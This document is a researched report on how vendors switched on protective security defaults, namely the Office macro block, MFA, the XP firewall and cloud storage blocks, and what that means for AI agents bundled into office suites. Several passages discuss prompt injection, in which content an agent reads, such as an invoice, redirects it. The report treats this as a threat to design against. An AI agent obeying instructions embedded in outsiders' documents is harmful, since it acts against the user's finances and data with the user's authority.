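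Attackers wrote messages into their documents telling the reader to press the button, often with an arrow and a plausible reason. They no longer needed a virus that copied itself, since they could prepare a file and email it to each victim. In June 2016 a US government alert, CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016), described a resurgence of macro malware and referred readers to Dormann's article. The button may not have been the only cause. Molyett blames a change in Office's file formats in 2007, which attackers exploited to hide the presence of macros.

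Most of the people at risk had little use for macros. Dormann imagined an organisation of 10,000 people in which only ten, all in finance, needed macros, and he saw no sense in letting the other 9,990 run them. If Microsoft had sold macros separately, the ten would probably have bought them and the rest would have gone without. Because macros came with the suite, all 10,000 people could run them, and an attacker needed to get only one person to run a malicious macro.

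### The same block as an option and as a default

In March 2016 Microsoft introduced a policy that let administrators block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet, including email attachments from outside the organisation. Microsoft described the policy in *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*. An employee who opened a blocked file could no longer enable the macro from within the document, but macros in the company's own files could still run.

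Microsoft supported the new policy with recent data from one of its security services, in which 98 per cent of threats aimed at Office used macros. It pointed out that its infection charts counted detections, which aren't necessarily successful attacks. Still, if the 98 per cent figure is roughly right, an administrator could have stopped most of the known attacks on Office by changing a few settings.

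Some administrators were keen to use the policy, and the most common request Microsoft received was to extend it to Office 2013, which it did in September (Microsoft, 2016). But in February 2022 the policy was still off unless an administrator turned it on, according to Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*.

When Microsoft announced the new default in 2022, it said only that "many customers" had followed its advice to block these macros, not how many organisations had turned on the block during those six years. The best published figures come from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency that surveys Australia's federal bodies every year. ASD's *Restrict Microsoft Office macros* shows that every level of protection in the agency's model requires an organisation to block macros in files from the internet. *The Commonwealth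 Cyber Security Posture in 2022* (ASD, 2022) reports that only 23 per cent of the bodies met Level 2 for macros in 2020–21, and 35 per cent in 2021–22. If bodies could count other measures that made up for gaps, the figures were 31 and 44 per cent.

Level 2 requires more than the internet block, such as disabling macros entirely for employees who don't need them. Some bodies that fell short may therefore have had the block in place, so the share using it was probably higher than 35 per cent. But these were government bodies whose own security agency told them to use the block and asked about it every year. An ordinary company with a part-time administrator seems less likely to have found the setting.

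Policies like this one work only with the enterprise edition of the programs, not the edition for smaller businesses, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Many of the firms least likely to have a security team therefore couldn't use the optional safeguard.

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block macros from the internet for everyone. The change applied to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio on Windows. It replaced the "Enable Content" button with a "Learn More" button that led to an article about the risks. Users could still run a macro by changing the file's properties, but this took several steps and some knowledge of how to do it.

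The change began reaching preview users on 12 April, but Microsoft withdrew it in early July. ITPro's *'This is a terrible idea'* reported that someone preparing a presentation on their company's macros noticed that the old behaviour had returned and asked on a Microsoft forum whether Microsoft had changed its mind. Microsoft replied that it was reversing the change because of customer feedback and promised that the reversal was temporary. It resumed the rollout on 20 July. Microsoft said it had used the time to make its instructions clearer, for example on what to do about files on a shared network drive.

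The block caused real problems for customers. One wrote on Microsoft's announcement page that their whole business was creating Excel reports for clients, and that clients now contacted them about the block every day. Another firm, which supplies a financial model as a macro-enabled workbook, bought a certificate to sign its code so that clients' IT teams would be more willing to trust it. By its account, which is only a single comment on a web page, the default led it to adopt a safety practice that had been optional for two decades, since Office 2000.

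Australian government bodies also improved after the change. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that the share meeting Level 2 for macros rose from 64 per cent in 2022–23 to 68 per cent the next year and 81 per cent in 2024–25. These figures count measures that make up for gaps, so the fairest starting point is the 44 per cent of 2021–22, which gives a first-year rise of 20 percentage points.

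The default can't be credited with all of the improvement, because from 1 July 2022 the government also required many of these bodies to reach Level 2 for macros and seven other kinds of protection. Those seven offer a rough comparison, since the new rule covered them but Microsoft's macro default did not. Measured the same way, none of them rose by more than 15 points that year, and one fell slightly. Macros improved most, as one would expect if the default had helped. But macros may also have been easier to fix, and the default met only one of the Level 2 conditions on them.

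### What happened to the attacks

Proofpoint sells email security and tracks criminal email campaigns. Its report *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using certain other file types rose by nearly 175 per cent. Proofpoint called this one of the largest shifts in email threats in recent history.

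Proofpoint's follow-up a year later, *Crime Finds a Way*, attributed the change in criminals' methods largely to Microsoft's decision to block macros by default. Macros had "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data for early 2023, according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023).

The block can't have caused much of the early decline, because hardly any ordinary users had it in June 2022, when the first set of figures ends. Preview users had been getting it for less than three months. It began reaching the main release channel on 27 July, and companies on the slowest update schedule didn't get it until January 2023.

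Attackers may have changed course because of the announcement, since a criminal group that depends on macros has good reason to try something else once Microsoft says macros will stop working. Proofpoint's researchers had expected such a move, and a Proofpoint analyst told ITPro in July that the change had already begun to influence attackers. If so, the best-known number resulted from the announcement rather than the setting.

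In the same months, Microsoft also turned off Excel 4.0 macros by default, an older kind of macro with a separate setting. The change began in October 2021 for customers who get updates early and finished in July 2022 for those who get them late. Proofpoint's 66 per cent covers both kinds, and the older kind was a large part of the total. In 2021 Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns with ordinary macros and nearly as many with Excel 4.0 macros, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

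But the Excel change can't explain the whole decline, because campaigns using ordinary macros fell too. Computer Weekly reported that Proofpoint counted just under 70 of these in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022. The fall is still large when measured from an average month instead of October. Almost 700 campaigns in a year is about 58 a month, and a drop from 58 to 21 is 64 per cent.

These numbers are small, though, and Proofpoint acknowledged that a single criminal group can notably affect them. Campaigns with Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was more active that month, and Emotet's activity dropped again in April. Proofpoint also sells protection against email attacks, so it benefits when readers believe that attackers are constantly inventing new ones.

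IBM's data also supports the later and larger fall. It found that spam emails carrying documents with ordinary macros fell by 93 per cent in a year, with almost none after late March 2023. Like Proofpoint, IBM sells security services, but it counted emails rather than campaigns, and by then the block had reached every update channel. Together, the two companies' figures are good evidence that criminals largely gave up on macros in email.

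The two firms' counts are much weaker evidence that fewer companies came to harm, because they measure attempts, and attackers who abandoned macros switched to other methods. Some of these methods worked because the file lost the mark showing it came from the internet before it reached the victim, so the block never applied. A company that judged its safety by the number of malicious macros it received would have thought the problem had almost vanished, even though the same criminals were still targeting its staff.

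The default did make attackers' work harder. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros then tried as many as six different methods in a month, which takes time and skill. Microsoft also closed part of one substitute route in November 2022, and the leading criminal groups then used it much less. No figures on successful break-ins show how much these changes reduced the damage, but having to give up their favourite method probably set attackers back.

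### Are agents like macros?

Macros and agents can both act on content from strangers with the user's authority. When the clerk from the invoice example opened an infected document in 1999, the macro could do anything the clerk could. An agent that reads the clerk's email today may be similarly exposed through prompt injection. Both also come inside software that nearly everyone has, so an attacker can try the same trick on thousands of companies.

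The failure of the Office 97 warning is probably the most useful precedent for agents, many of which can ask for approval before they act. If an agent asks the clerk to approve 60 ordinary invoices a day, the clerk will soon approve every request without reading it, including the one with changed bank details. Requests that are rare and look different from routine ones should work better. Microsoft's 2016 policy followed this reasoning by giving files from the internet a stricter notice, so that employees could tell a risky file from a normal one.

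The analogy with macros is limited because an agent's instructions are harder to separate from the content it reads. A macro is a distinct part of a file, so Office can find it, refuse to run it and still show the text. An agent receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as language. Nothing in an invoice marks a sentence as a command, and a sentence that is harmless in one task can be harmful in another. The only way to block such commands as completely as Office blocks macros would be to stop the agent from reading anything written by outsiders, and then it couldn't process invoices.

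Part of the 2022 design could still carry over. Office checked where a file came from, rather than whether its macro was malicious, and blocked macros in unfamiliar files from the internet. A vendor could treat agents similarly, for instance by letting an agent summarise an outsider's email freely but requiring a person's approval before it changes a payment or sends a file in the same task. The weakness would also be similar. Some files lost the mark showing that they came from the internet, and text loses its origin when an employee copies it from an email into an internal document. The agent may then treat that text as the company's own.

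Switching agents off for everyone who doesn't need them would also be a greater loss than switching off macros. In Dormann's example, 9,990 people out of 10,000 could do without macros, and most of them would never have noticed the loss. Vendors sell agents as useful to nearly every employee, so a default that kept agents from most staff would defeat the product's purpose. Protection therefore has to come mainly from limits on what an agent can do.

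A vendor can correct a dangerous behaviour in an agent faster than Microsoft could block macros, because an agent runs largely in the vendor's cloud. The vendor can make the change for every customer in a day, including those who never install updates. Many copies of Office were installed on customers' own computers, and Microsoft had to change them version by version. The macro block took nine months to get from preview users to the slowest business customers, and Microsoft Project, the planning program, got it only in August 2024. After the change, macros still ran in files where the user had already clicked "Enable Content".

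The vendor can loosen a protection just as quickly. In July 2022 Microsoft withdrew its new default of blocking macros, and customers who relied on it lost that protection. The person who raised the matter on the forum had found out by accident. Organisations whose administrators had set the 2016 policy themselves stayed protected.

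## What happens when the protection is the default?

Large vendors have switched on several protections for customers who hadn't asked for them, including the macro block and others for signing in, home computers and cloud storage. These defaults usually reached far more people than advice had. Their effect on harm is harder to establish, because most of the figures come from the vendors, who also chose what to compare.

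### A second proof of identity

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, usually a code or a prompt on the user's phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Microsoft started offering it to organisations in 2014, but few took it up. Miller (2025), an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, recalls that when Microsoft first offered MFA to all its office tenants, less than 2 per cent of monthly users had it. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reports that by January 2020 only about 9 per cent of organisations' users ever encountered MFA, on the most optimistic measure. Weinert, who led Microsoft's work on identity security, did not blame price or availability, and said Microsoft had tried "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops" to promote it.

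In October 2019 Microsoft began giving new tenants a package called security defaults, regardless of licence. It requires everyone in the tenant to register for MFA and asks for the second proof mainly when someone signs in from a new device or app. It also turns off older sign-in methods that can't handle MFA. By January 2020 more than 60,000 new tenants had received the package and only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to write their own, more detailed rules. About 5,000 other tenants had opted in.

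*Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that the package covered more than 30 million organisations by May 2022. Microsoft also says in its marketing that it enabled security defaults for 20 million customers on free tenants and that 94 per cent keep them.

The best evidence on overall uptake is indirect. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated how many Microsoft business accounts with and without MFA attackers broke into during part of 2022. Dividing the estimated number of break-ins in each group by that group's estimated break-in rate gives about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so slightly more than half had it. They also report that MFA use grew by over 400 per cent between 2019 and 2022. The default can't explain all of that growth,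 since many institutions were making MFA compulsory in the same years.

MFA coverage was still incomplete afterwards. Datadog's 2023 *State of Cloud Security* found that every user signed in with MFA in only 20 per cent of organisations using Microsoft's Azure cloud in October 2023. Datadog sells cloud security and thinks its customers are probably more careful than average.

Google did something similar for its general users. Fortune (2021) reported that in October 2021 Google planned to enrol 150 million accounts in two-step verification, its name for MFA, by the end of the year, and expected to require it of everyone eventually. The following February, Kim (2022) announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled over 150 million people and that break-ins among them had fallen by 50 per cent. Google didn't say what share of users had the protection beforehand.

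### How many break-ins did it prevent?

Meyer and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, started with a set of accounts with suspicious activity that specialists had checked by hand, and scaled the results up to all accounts. They estimated that attackers broke into 1.0071 per cent of accounts without MFA and 0.0079 per cent of accounts with it, a 99.22 per cent reduction in risk.

However, nobody assigned MFA at random, and organisations that use it probably take other precautions too. A second test in the same paper partly avoids this problem. It covered 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6 per cent of those attacks. Without MFA, a correct password would normally have been enough to get in, so the owners' carefulness can't easily explain the result.

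This is good evidence that MFA works for the accounts that have it, but the reported benefits of giving it to everyone by default are smaller.

| Who had the protection | Reported fall in break-ins | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Business accounts with MFA (Meyer and colleagues) | 99% | Business accounts without it |
| Microsoft's consumer accounts, challenged at risky sign-ins (Weinert, 2020) | About 83% (a sixfold fall) | The same service in earlier years |
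| Tenants on security defaults (Weinert, 2022) | 80% | All tenants |
| Google users enrolled automatically (Kim) | 50% | Unclear |

The 80 per cent figure compares tenants on security defaults with all tenants, a group that includes them and big companies with stricter rules of their own. Many of the tenants on security defaults were also new. If thieves are less interested in new companies with little in their mailboxes, the figure overstates the default's effect. But Weinert says that companies without an IT team suffer the most break-ins, which would bias the comparison the other way.

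Google's figure is even harder to interpret. 9to5Google (2022) reported it as a comparison with people who weren't enrolled, but Google's current text reads like a before-and-after comparison of the same people. The difference matters because Google automatically enrolled only accounts that were already suitably set up, as HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) noted, and the accounts of people who keep their details in order may be harder to break into anyway. Google also didn't publish the number of break-ins, as Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* pointed out, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

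Still, a fall of 50 per cent is plausible. It might be smaller than 99 per cent partly because Google already challenged suspicious sign-ins before it enrolled anyone, so some of the benefit had arrived earlier. A company deciding whether a default is worth the trouble should probably expect a fall of 50 to 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty, and treat 99 per cent as the result when everyone uses the protection.

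Attackers have also adapted. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) describes two ways into Microsoft 365 that can get past MFA. The attacker either sits between the user and the real sign-in page or gets the user to grant a malicious app access to the mailbox.

The malicious app is the more relevant case for agents. MFA checks who is signing in but does little about software that already has permission to act. It doesn't stop prompt injection in the clerk's invoices, because the clerk signed in properly before the agent started work.

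### The Windows firewall

Windows XP came with a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic, but it was normally off. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed only in mid-July, and victims didn't have to open or click anything. The same week, Microsoft decided to change the firewall setting in new shipments of Windows XP, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

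Existing users got the change a year later with Service Pack 2, a large update that turned the firewall on in almost all configurations. By July 2005 Microsoft had distributed over 218 million copies, equal to 59 per cent of the estimated 371 million installations of Windows XP. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (2005) suggests the real share was higher because a company could download one copy and install it on many machines.

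The internet provider AOL and the National Cyber Security Alliance, a US non-profit, checked home computers for firewalls in two surveys. In October 2004, scans found a firewall on 33 per cent of the computers, although 63 per cent of people believed they had one, according to ClickZ's *Online Safety*. A year later, technicians found one in 78 per cent of 354 homes. The share with a properly configured firewall doubled from 28 to 56 per cent, and the researchers credited Microsoft's new default, according to InternetNews' *Consumers Whistling Past the Security Graveyard*.

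The survey's figures don't fully support that. AOL/NCSA (2005) recorded that 71 per cent of the firewalls were hardware only, such as a box between the computer and the internet connection. Homes with only a hardware firewall therefore made up about 55 per cent of the sample, more than the share with any firewall the year before. Hardware must account for at least half of the increase, which leaves at most half for Microsoft's default.

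Infections fell among people who had Service Pack 2. In July 2005 Microsoft said these users were "13 to 15 times less likely" to catch some of the most common malware than people on earlier versions of XP, according to InternetNews' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* (2005). The following year Microsoft published data from its malware removal tool. Computers with Service Pack 2 made up 89 per cent of those the tool had cleaned. After adjusting for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows, they made up 3 per cent, while computers with earlier versions of XP made up 63 per cent.

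In CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006), Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report, said he couldn't claim the update was the only reason. The update also encouraged people to turn on automatic repairs, and people who install updates may be less inclined to open strange attachments. Service Pack 2 contained so many other fixes that the firewall's contribution can't be isolated.

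Later worms spread by other routes. eWeek's *Conficker* explained that the default firewall blocked attacks on the flaw that the Conficker worm exploited, but a common exception for sharing files and printers let the worm through. Conficker could also guess or steal passwords, and a firewall is of little use against someone who has the right password. By 2012 Microsoft attributed 92 per cent of Conficker infections to weak or stolen passwords and only 8 per cent to machines that lacked the patch, Dark Reading (2012) reported.

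### Storage that can't be opened by accident

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out online storage in containers called buckets. A new bucket has always been private, but its settings are complicated, and many customers have opened one to the internet by mistake. In 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, which keeps a bucket private even if someone gets the other settings wrong.

The block was on from the start for buckets that people created by hand on the AWS website, but until April 2023 it stayed optional for buckets created by programs. The new default applied in every AWS region by 28 April 2023 (AWS, 2023). AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) promised "no change for existing buckets".

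Datadog found that the share of its customers' buckets with the block rose from 52 per cent in October 2022 to 72 per cent a year later and 79 per cent in September 2024. The new default probably explains only part of the first jump. For new buckets alone to account for it, the total number of buckets would have had to grow by about 71 per cent in a year, assuming every new bucket had the block and customers deleted no old ones. Datadog also credits greater awareness of the problem. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that adoption was levelling off by 2025.

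The share of buckets that were actually public hardly changed, from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 1.48 per cent in 2024. Most of the buckets that gained the block had presumably been private already, so it only protected them from being made public later. Some buckets are also public on purpose, for example to publish images for a company's website. A scan by the security firm Tenable found sensitive data in nearly one in ten publicly accessible storage buckets, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

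Azure had a different result after Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023. The share of public containers fell from 5 to 2.6 per cent within about a year. New containers alone could have caused this only if the total number of containers had nearly doubled. More likely, some customers also blocked public access to old ones, or Datadog's sample changed.

Risky defaults persist as much as protective ones do. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, examined Foundry, Microsoft's service for building on AI models. Foundry resources come with working long-lived keys, which are passwords that programs use and that stay valid until somebody removes them. Ninety-seven per cent of Azure organisations leave this default unchanged. On Bedrock, Amazon's rival service, only 17 per cent of organisations use the equivalent keys. The Azure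 figure counts organisations where the keys are available, whether or not they use them, so the real gap is probably smaller, but the default very likely contributes to it.

### Why protective defaults come late

Microsoft offered a way to block macros from the internet for six years before making it the default. The delay between offering the protection and making it the default was about five years for both MFA and storage buckets created by programs. In each case, the vendor was already recommending the protection during that time.

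The main reason is that a protection can break work that depends on the old behaviour. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government alert, told people to back up their data before installing the update because some programs might stop working properly. Security defaults block old email programs that don't support MFA. AWS's *Heads-Up* told customers to review their code before the storage change, after which a script that tried to make a new bucket public would get an error. Each breakage can also lead to another call to the vendor's support staff.

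Vendors may overestimate how much a protective default would break. Datadog's 2024 edition looked at a setting that forces rented AWS servers to use a safer method of fetching their credentials. Only 32 per cent of servers enforced it, though 70 per cent had used only the safer method for two weeks, so more than half of the servers that could have adopted the setting without visible effect hadn't done so.

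Meyer and colleagues point out that MFA also adds steps to signing in and can lock people out of their accounts. But Microsoft's experience with consumers suggests that some support costs go down. Weinert reported that after Microsoft introduced a security minimum that included registering a second factor, the share of people who could recover a lost password without help rose from under 20 per cent to over 90. There was "some angst" about needing MFA to play Xbox, but account retention rose by more than 10 per cent between 2014 and 2019.

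Opt-outs have also been rare where figures exist. One reason may be that Microsoft offered security defaults first to tenants it expected to have little trouble with them. That makes the 94 per cent figure a weaker forecast for other tenants.

Testing also takes time. In July, Microsoft (2026) gave Baseline Security Mode, a newer set of protective settings, as an example of its "secure by default" principle. Before releasing the settings more widely, Microsoft tried them in its own tenant to see how they affected work and how they failed. A vendor can test limits on agents the same way, though its employees' files and habits won't resemble those of a small accountancy firm.

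### Why existing customers wait longest

Vendors usually turn on a protection by default for new customers first, because new customers have no old programs that it could break. Microsoft promised to make the XP firewall a default in new shipments first. AWS changed its default only for new buckets, and Azure only for new storage accounts. Microsoft introduced security defaults for new tenants in October 2019 but began extending them to existing tenants only in late June 2022.

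When Microsoft extended security defaults to existing tenants, it began with the easiest cases: those that had no access rules of their own, hadn't used security defaults before and had nobody signing in through outdated programs. Administrators could accept the change, refuse it or postpone it for up to 14 days. Once it took effect, users had another 14 days to register. Microsoft expected to protect another 60 million accounts.

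Datadog's 2024 edition shows the resulting gap between new and old servers. Of those started in the previous two weeks, 42 per cent enforced the safer method of fetching credentials, compared with 10 per cent of those more than a year old. Brad Geesaman, a security engineer quoted in the 2023 edition, said loose initial settings "tend to have inertia" once the system works.

A protection that only newcomers get spreads slowly. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 tenants, gains 100 a year and protects only the new ones. After three years 300 of its 1,300 tenants have the protection, or 23 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that nobody leaves or opts in.)

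Bundled agents, by contrast, tend to reach existing customers as well as new ones. Microsoft enables them in every tenant with Copilot licences. If it gave a new safeguard only to new tenants, all 1,300 tenants in the example would get the agents, but the 1,000 older ones, which have had the most time to accumulate forgotten files and loose permissions, would not get the safeguard. A vendor that wants its safeguards to reach the same tenants as its agents has to switch them on for existing customers too, and accept the complaints.

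### What the rules require

Vendors have mostly set these defaults when it suited them. Three sets of rules now push vendors or their customers towards protective defaults, but each has a gap in its coverage of cloud-hosted agents.

The weakest of these is the Secure by Design pledge, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched in May 2024. Microsoft, Google and AWS were among the first to sign. Signatories promise to work towards seven goals within a year, including a measurable increase in the use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and better evidence of break-ins for customers. The pledge covers cloud services, so it can apply to the systems that agents run on. But it is voluntary, carries no penalty of its own, and none of its goals limits what an agent may read or do.

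The EU's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers to sell products with digital elements in a secure default configuration, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The Act came into force in December 2024. Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, and the requirement on defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from the requirement on defaults unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

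Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the vendor delivers it. The Act applies to software products and to any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs for one of its functions. The cloud part of an agent built into an installed copy of Word would probably count. An agent that people use only through a website may well not, because the EU left cloud services in themselves mainly to a separate law, the NIS2 Directive. That law requires providers to manage their security risks but doesn't contain the same rule on product defaults. The Act also leaves much to the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so a vendor might argue that an agent that can open whatever its user can open is already secure by default.

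Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018, including to cloud services. It requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can access it. The invoice agent doesn't need to read the salary folder to match invoices to purchase orders, so a default that lets it search that folder would be hard to defend.

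But the duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The clerk's employer is normally the controller for the clerk's invoices, and the suite's vendor processes the data on the employer's behalf. The GDPR only encourages software makers to design products that help their customers comply. So if the employer keeps the initial settings the vendor chose for the agent, the employer is responsible for them.

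## How do IT departments respond to software they did not choose?

When a finance director wants to buy an invoice agent from an outside firm, the IT department usually hears about it before anyone uses it, because somebody has to pay for it. Organisations have built most of their checks around the purchase. When a vendor adds a similar agent to an office suite, there is no purchase to trigger those checks, and the IT department has to notice the vendor's message to find out about it.

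### The path for a tool that somebody buys

Universities are convenient examples because they often publish their purchasing rules, though a private company may be quicker or less strict. Under Western Washington University's *Software Review Process*, an employee first submits a request form, and staff check it against the university's existing licences. If they approve, the employee submits a contract request. A review of 14 to 90 days follows, which may involve the information security, accessibility and privacy offices, and the purchase begins after that. The university's estimates for each step add up to between 24 and 122 days.

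Other universities review similar things. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Assessment Process and Responsibilities* covers security, how people will sign in, disaster recovery, and accessibility. The assessment typically takes two to four weeks, during which lawyers also work on the contract. The University of Minnesota allows three to six weeks for its security office's part of the risk assessment, and then reviews the contract and privacy. University at Buffalo's *Software and Web-based Services Review Process* also lets reviewers clear a product "with conditions", which for an invoice agent might mean keeping it away from payroll.

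After signing the contract, a careful organisation pilots the tool with a small group before giving it to everyone. This pilot is often the first time anyone sees what the tool does with the organisation's real files.

| Step | Agent bought separately | Agent added to the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An employee explains what it is for | Nobody has to ask |
| Security and privacy review | Happens before the purchase | Happens only if somebody starts one |
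| Contract | Lawyers negotiate terms for the data | The existing contract usually applies |
| Pilot | A small group tries it | Everyone with the right licence may get it at once |
| Rollout | IT connects it to chosen data | It already has a connection to the user's files |

Losing some of these steps does little harm. If the organisation has already checked how Microsoft runs its data centres and signs people in, a new feature in Word doesn't change those findings. But the earlier review can't have covered what an agent does with the files, because the software had no agent then.

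Some organisations make staff go through the purchasing process even for free software. The University of Connecticut's *Software and Cloud Services Acquisition and Renewals Process* (2021) requires staff to submit free and trial software as a $0.00 order so that the contract, privacy and security reviews can take place. This rule covers a free account that an employee wants to open, but it would not cover an agent that appears in a program the university already has, because no employee would think of ordering it.

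Organisations could review the suite again at renewal, and the UT System, which runs public universities in Texas, warns its staff that security and privacy issues may come up even then. But under a three-year contract, the agent could be in use for most of that time before the review. The law firm Marks & Clerk recommends a review whenever a tool that handles sensitive data gains a new AI feature, however the vendor describes it. The firm also suggests requiring advance notice in contracts and keeping a quick way to turn features off.

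A rule that sends every AI feature to review works best when those features are few and separate. StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) reported that US state and local security leaders at a 2026 conference said it may no longer make sense to ask vendors whether a product contains AI and whether customers can turn it off. If nearly every product contains some AI, the rule will overwhelm reviewers, who would have to concentrate on features that gain access to new data or can act without a person.

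### What remains is a message

Microsoft uses the Message Center, a page for Microsoft 365 administrators, to announce changes. Microsoft's *Practical Scenarios*, a guide by community contributors, says there are over 1,400 announcements a year, while an earlier version said over 1,000. Jain (2026), writing for a company that sells software for tracking these changes, puts the number for large tenants at over 2,500 in one year, or about ten every working day.

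If an administrator spent five minutes on each Message Center notification, 1,400 of them would take about 117 hours a year, or three working weeks, and 2,500 would take more than five weeks. Most notifications will not matter to a given organisation, but somebody has to read far enough to find that out. A reader commenting on Office 365 for IT Pros' *Why It’s Important to Read Message Center Notifications* (2022) wrote that "you kind of need a dedicated person to go through them", which an administrator with many other jobs can't be.

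The community guide describes good and bad practice. At the lowest level, nobody is responsible for the messages, so everyone ignores them and changes come as a surprise. In a more capable organisation, IT staff meet every week, turn the messages into tasks and take some of them to a board that reviews changes. The guide gives no figures for how many organisations work this way.

Even an administrator who reads every notice may have little time to act. On 15 May 2026, Microsoft's *MC1311968* (2026) announced that a preview of Copilot in SharePoint, the suite's file storage and intranet program, would start reaching tenants in mid-June unless they opted out. That left about a month, enough for a quick review at Western Washington but not for a slow one. Release dates can also change. Microsoft had planned a worldwide release in mid-January 2026 of guides to help administrators prepare for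 Copilot, but its *MC1192665* postponed the release to mid-March.

Microsoft now lets administrators delay eligible major features by 30 days by choosing "Deferred release", under a system described in *MC1282306* (2026) that began to apply to Copilot features in late May. The default, "Standard release", has no delay. The organisations that pay least attention to Microsoft's messages are therefore the least likely to have the extra month, although they could use it most.

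Microsoft makes a reasonable case against holding back every change. It gives the example of 720 changes a year and warns that customers who stop each one for evaluation can fall behind. At that rate of 60 a month, a department that could evaluate only 40 (a hypothetical figure) would have a backlog of 240 by the end of the year. Microsoft also rates how relevant each message announcing a change is to the organisation, based partly on how much its staff use the app concerned. This helps with sorting, but it could put a risky new agent low on the list if few people use that app yet.

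### How long controls took in earlier cases

IT departments have dealt with unchosen technology before, and it usually took years for good controls to arrive.

When the iPhone came out in 2007, companies had no way to require a passcode on it, encrypt business data or erase a lost phone remotely, Computerworld reported in 2010. Employees brought their phones to work anyway, and IT departments might not know which devices people were using or what for. Apple announced support for Microsoft's Exchange mail server and remote erasing in March 2008 (Apple, 2008). But companies could not easily manage large numbers of iPhones until June 2010, when Apple released the device management service it had previewed in April (Apple, 2010). The service let a company's server configure, check, lock or erase a phone over the air.

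Other companies couldn't have built this themselves, because the service had to run constantly in the background and only Apple could arrange that. Once Apple opened it to them, they moved quickly. Computerworld counted seven management products on sale or due by the end of 2010, all but one of which also handled other makes of phone. Official advice took longer, and the US standards agency NIST did not update its 2008 guide to address the spread of employees' own devices until June 2013, according to GCN's *Mobile security guide* (2013). The new version, *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), covered both company and personal phones.

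Employees chose those phones themselves, so the phones resemble standalone agents more than bundled ones. The next case came from inside the office suite. On 21 October 2019, Microsoft told administrators that from 19 November employees would be able to buy licences for its Power Platform products with their own credit cards, without asking IT. People use these products to build simple apps, automate tasks and chart data. Administrators would see the purchases but be unable to stop them, which Petri's *Microsoft to Office 365 Users* called "incredible".

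Administrators were furious when Microsoft planned to let employees buy its software themselves. "YOU'D BETTER offer a switch for organizations to turn this off," one wrote, according to techpartner.news' *Microsoft delays self-service software purchasing plan*. Others looked for workarounds, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Disabling Azure Active Directory Service Principal Might Block Power Platform Self-Service Purchases* (2019) described one that might work. Microsoft argued that employees were already buying outside software without IT's knowledge, so letting them buy Microsoft's own would keep the purchases visible (ITPro's *Microsoft U-turns on ‘completely insane’ self-service scheme*). Defenders of bundled agents make the same argument about unsanctioned use.

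Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Rethinks Self-Service Purchasing for Power Platform* (2019) reported that Microsoft had earlier said organisations could not block self-service purchases of Power Platform products. Microsoft reversed this position after ten days. On 31 October, in *The announcement regarding self-service purchase capabilities for Power Platform products* (2019), it promised administrators an off switch on 19 November and moved the launch to 14 January 2020, eight weeks after the switch would arrive.

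The control was awkward, however, because administrators had to type commands and block each product separately. Microsoft added a settings page only in autumn 2024, according to its *MC853238* (2024). There is still no single command that blocks everything, and Microsoft allows purchases of each new product by default. It did so for Copilot, which it added to the list in October 2024, so an administrator who had blocked every product in 2020 would have had to block Copilot separately.

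The third case is Teams, which gives each new team its own SharePoint site for files. In many organisations, any employee could create a team. Redmond describes rapid growth in the number of sites after Microsoft introduced Groups, the membership system behind Teams, and then Teams itself in 2017. Organisations could set old teams to expire unless their owners renewed them, but owners of busy teams then had to keep renewing them manually. Petri noted that by October 2019 Microsoft had made automatic renewal of active teams generally available. This made expiry more convenient, but removing unused teams doesn't change who can open the files in the remaining ones.

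| What arrived | When | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 2007 | Remote management, June 2010 | About 3 years |
| Employees' own software purchases | January 2020 | Off switch by typed command, November 2019 | None: 8 weeks early |
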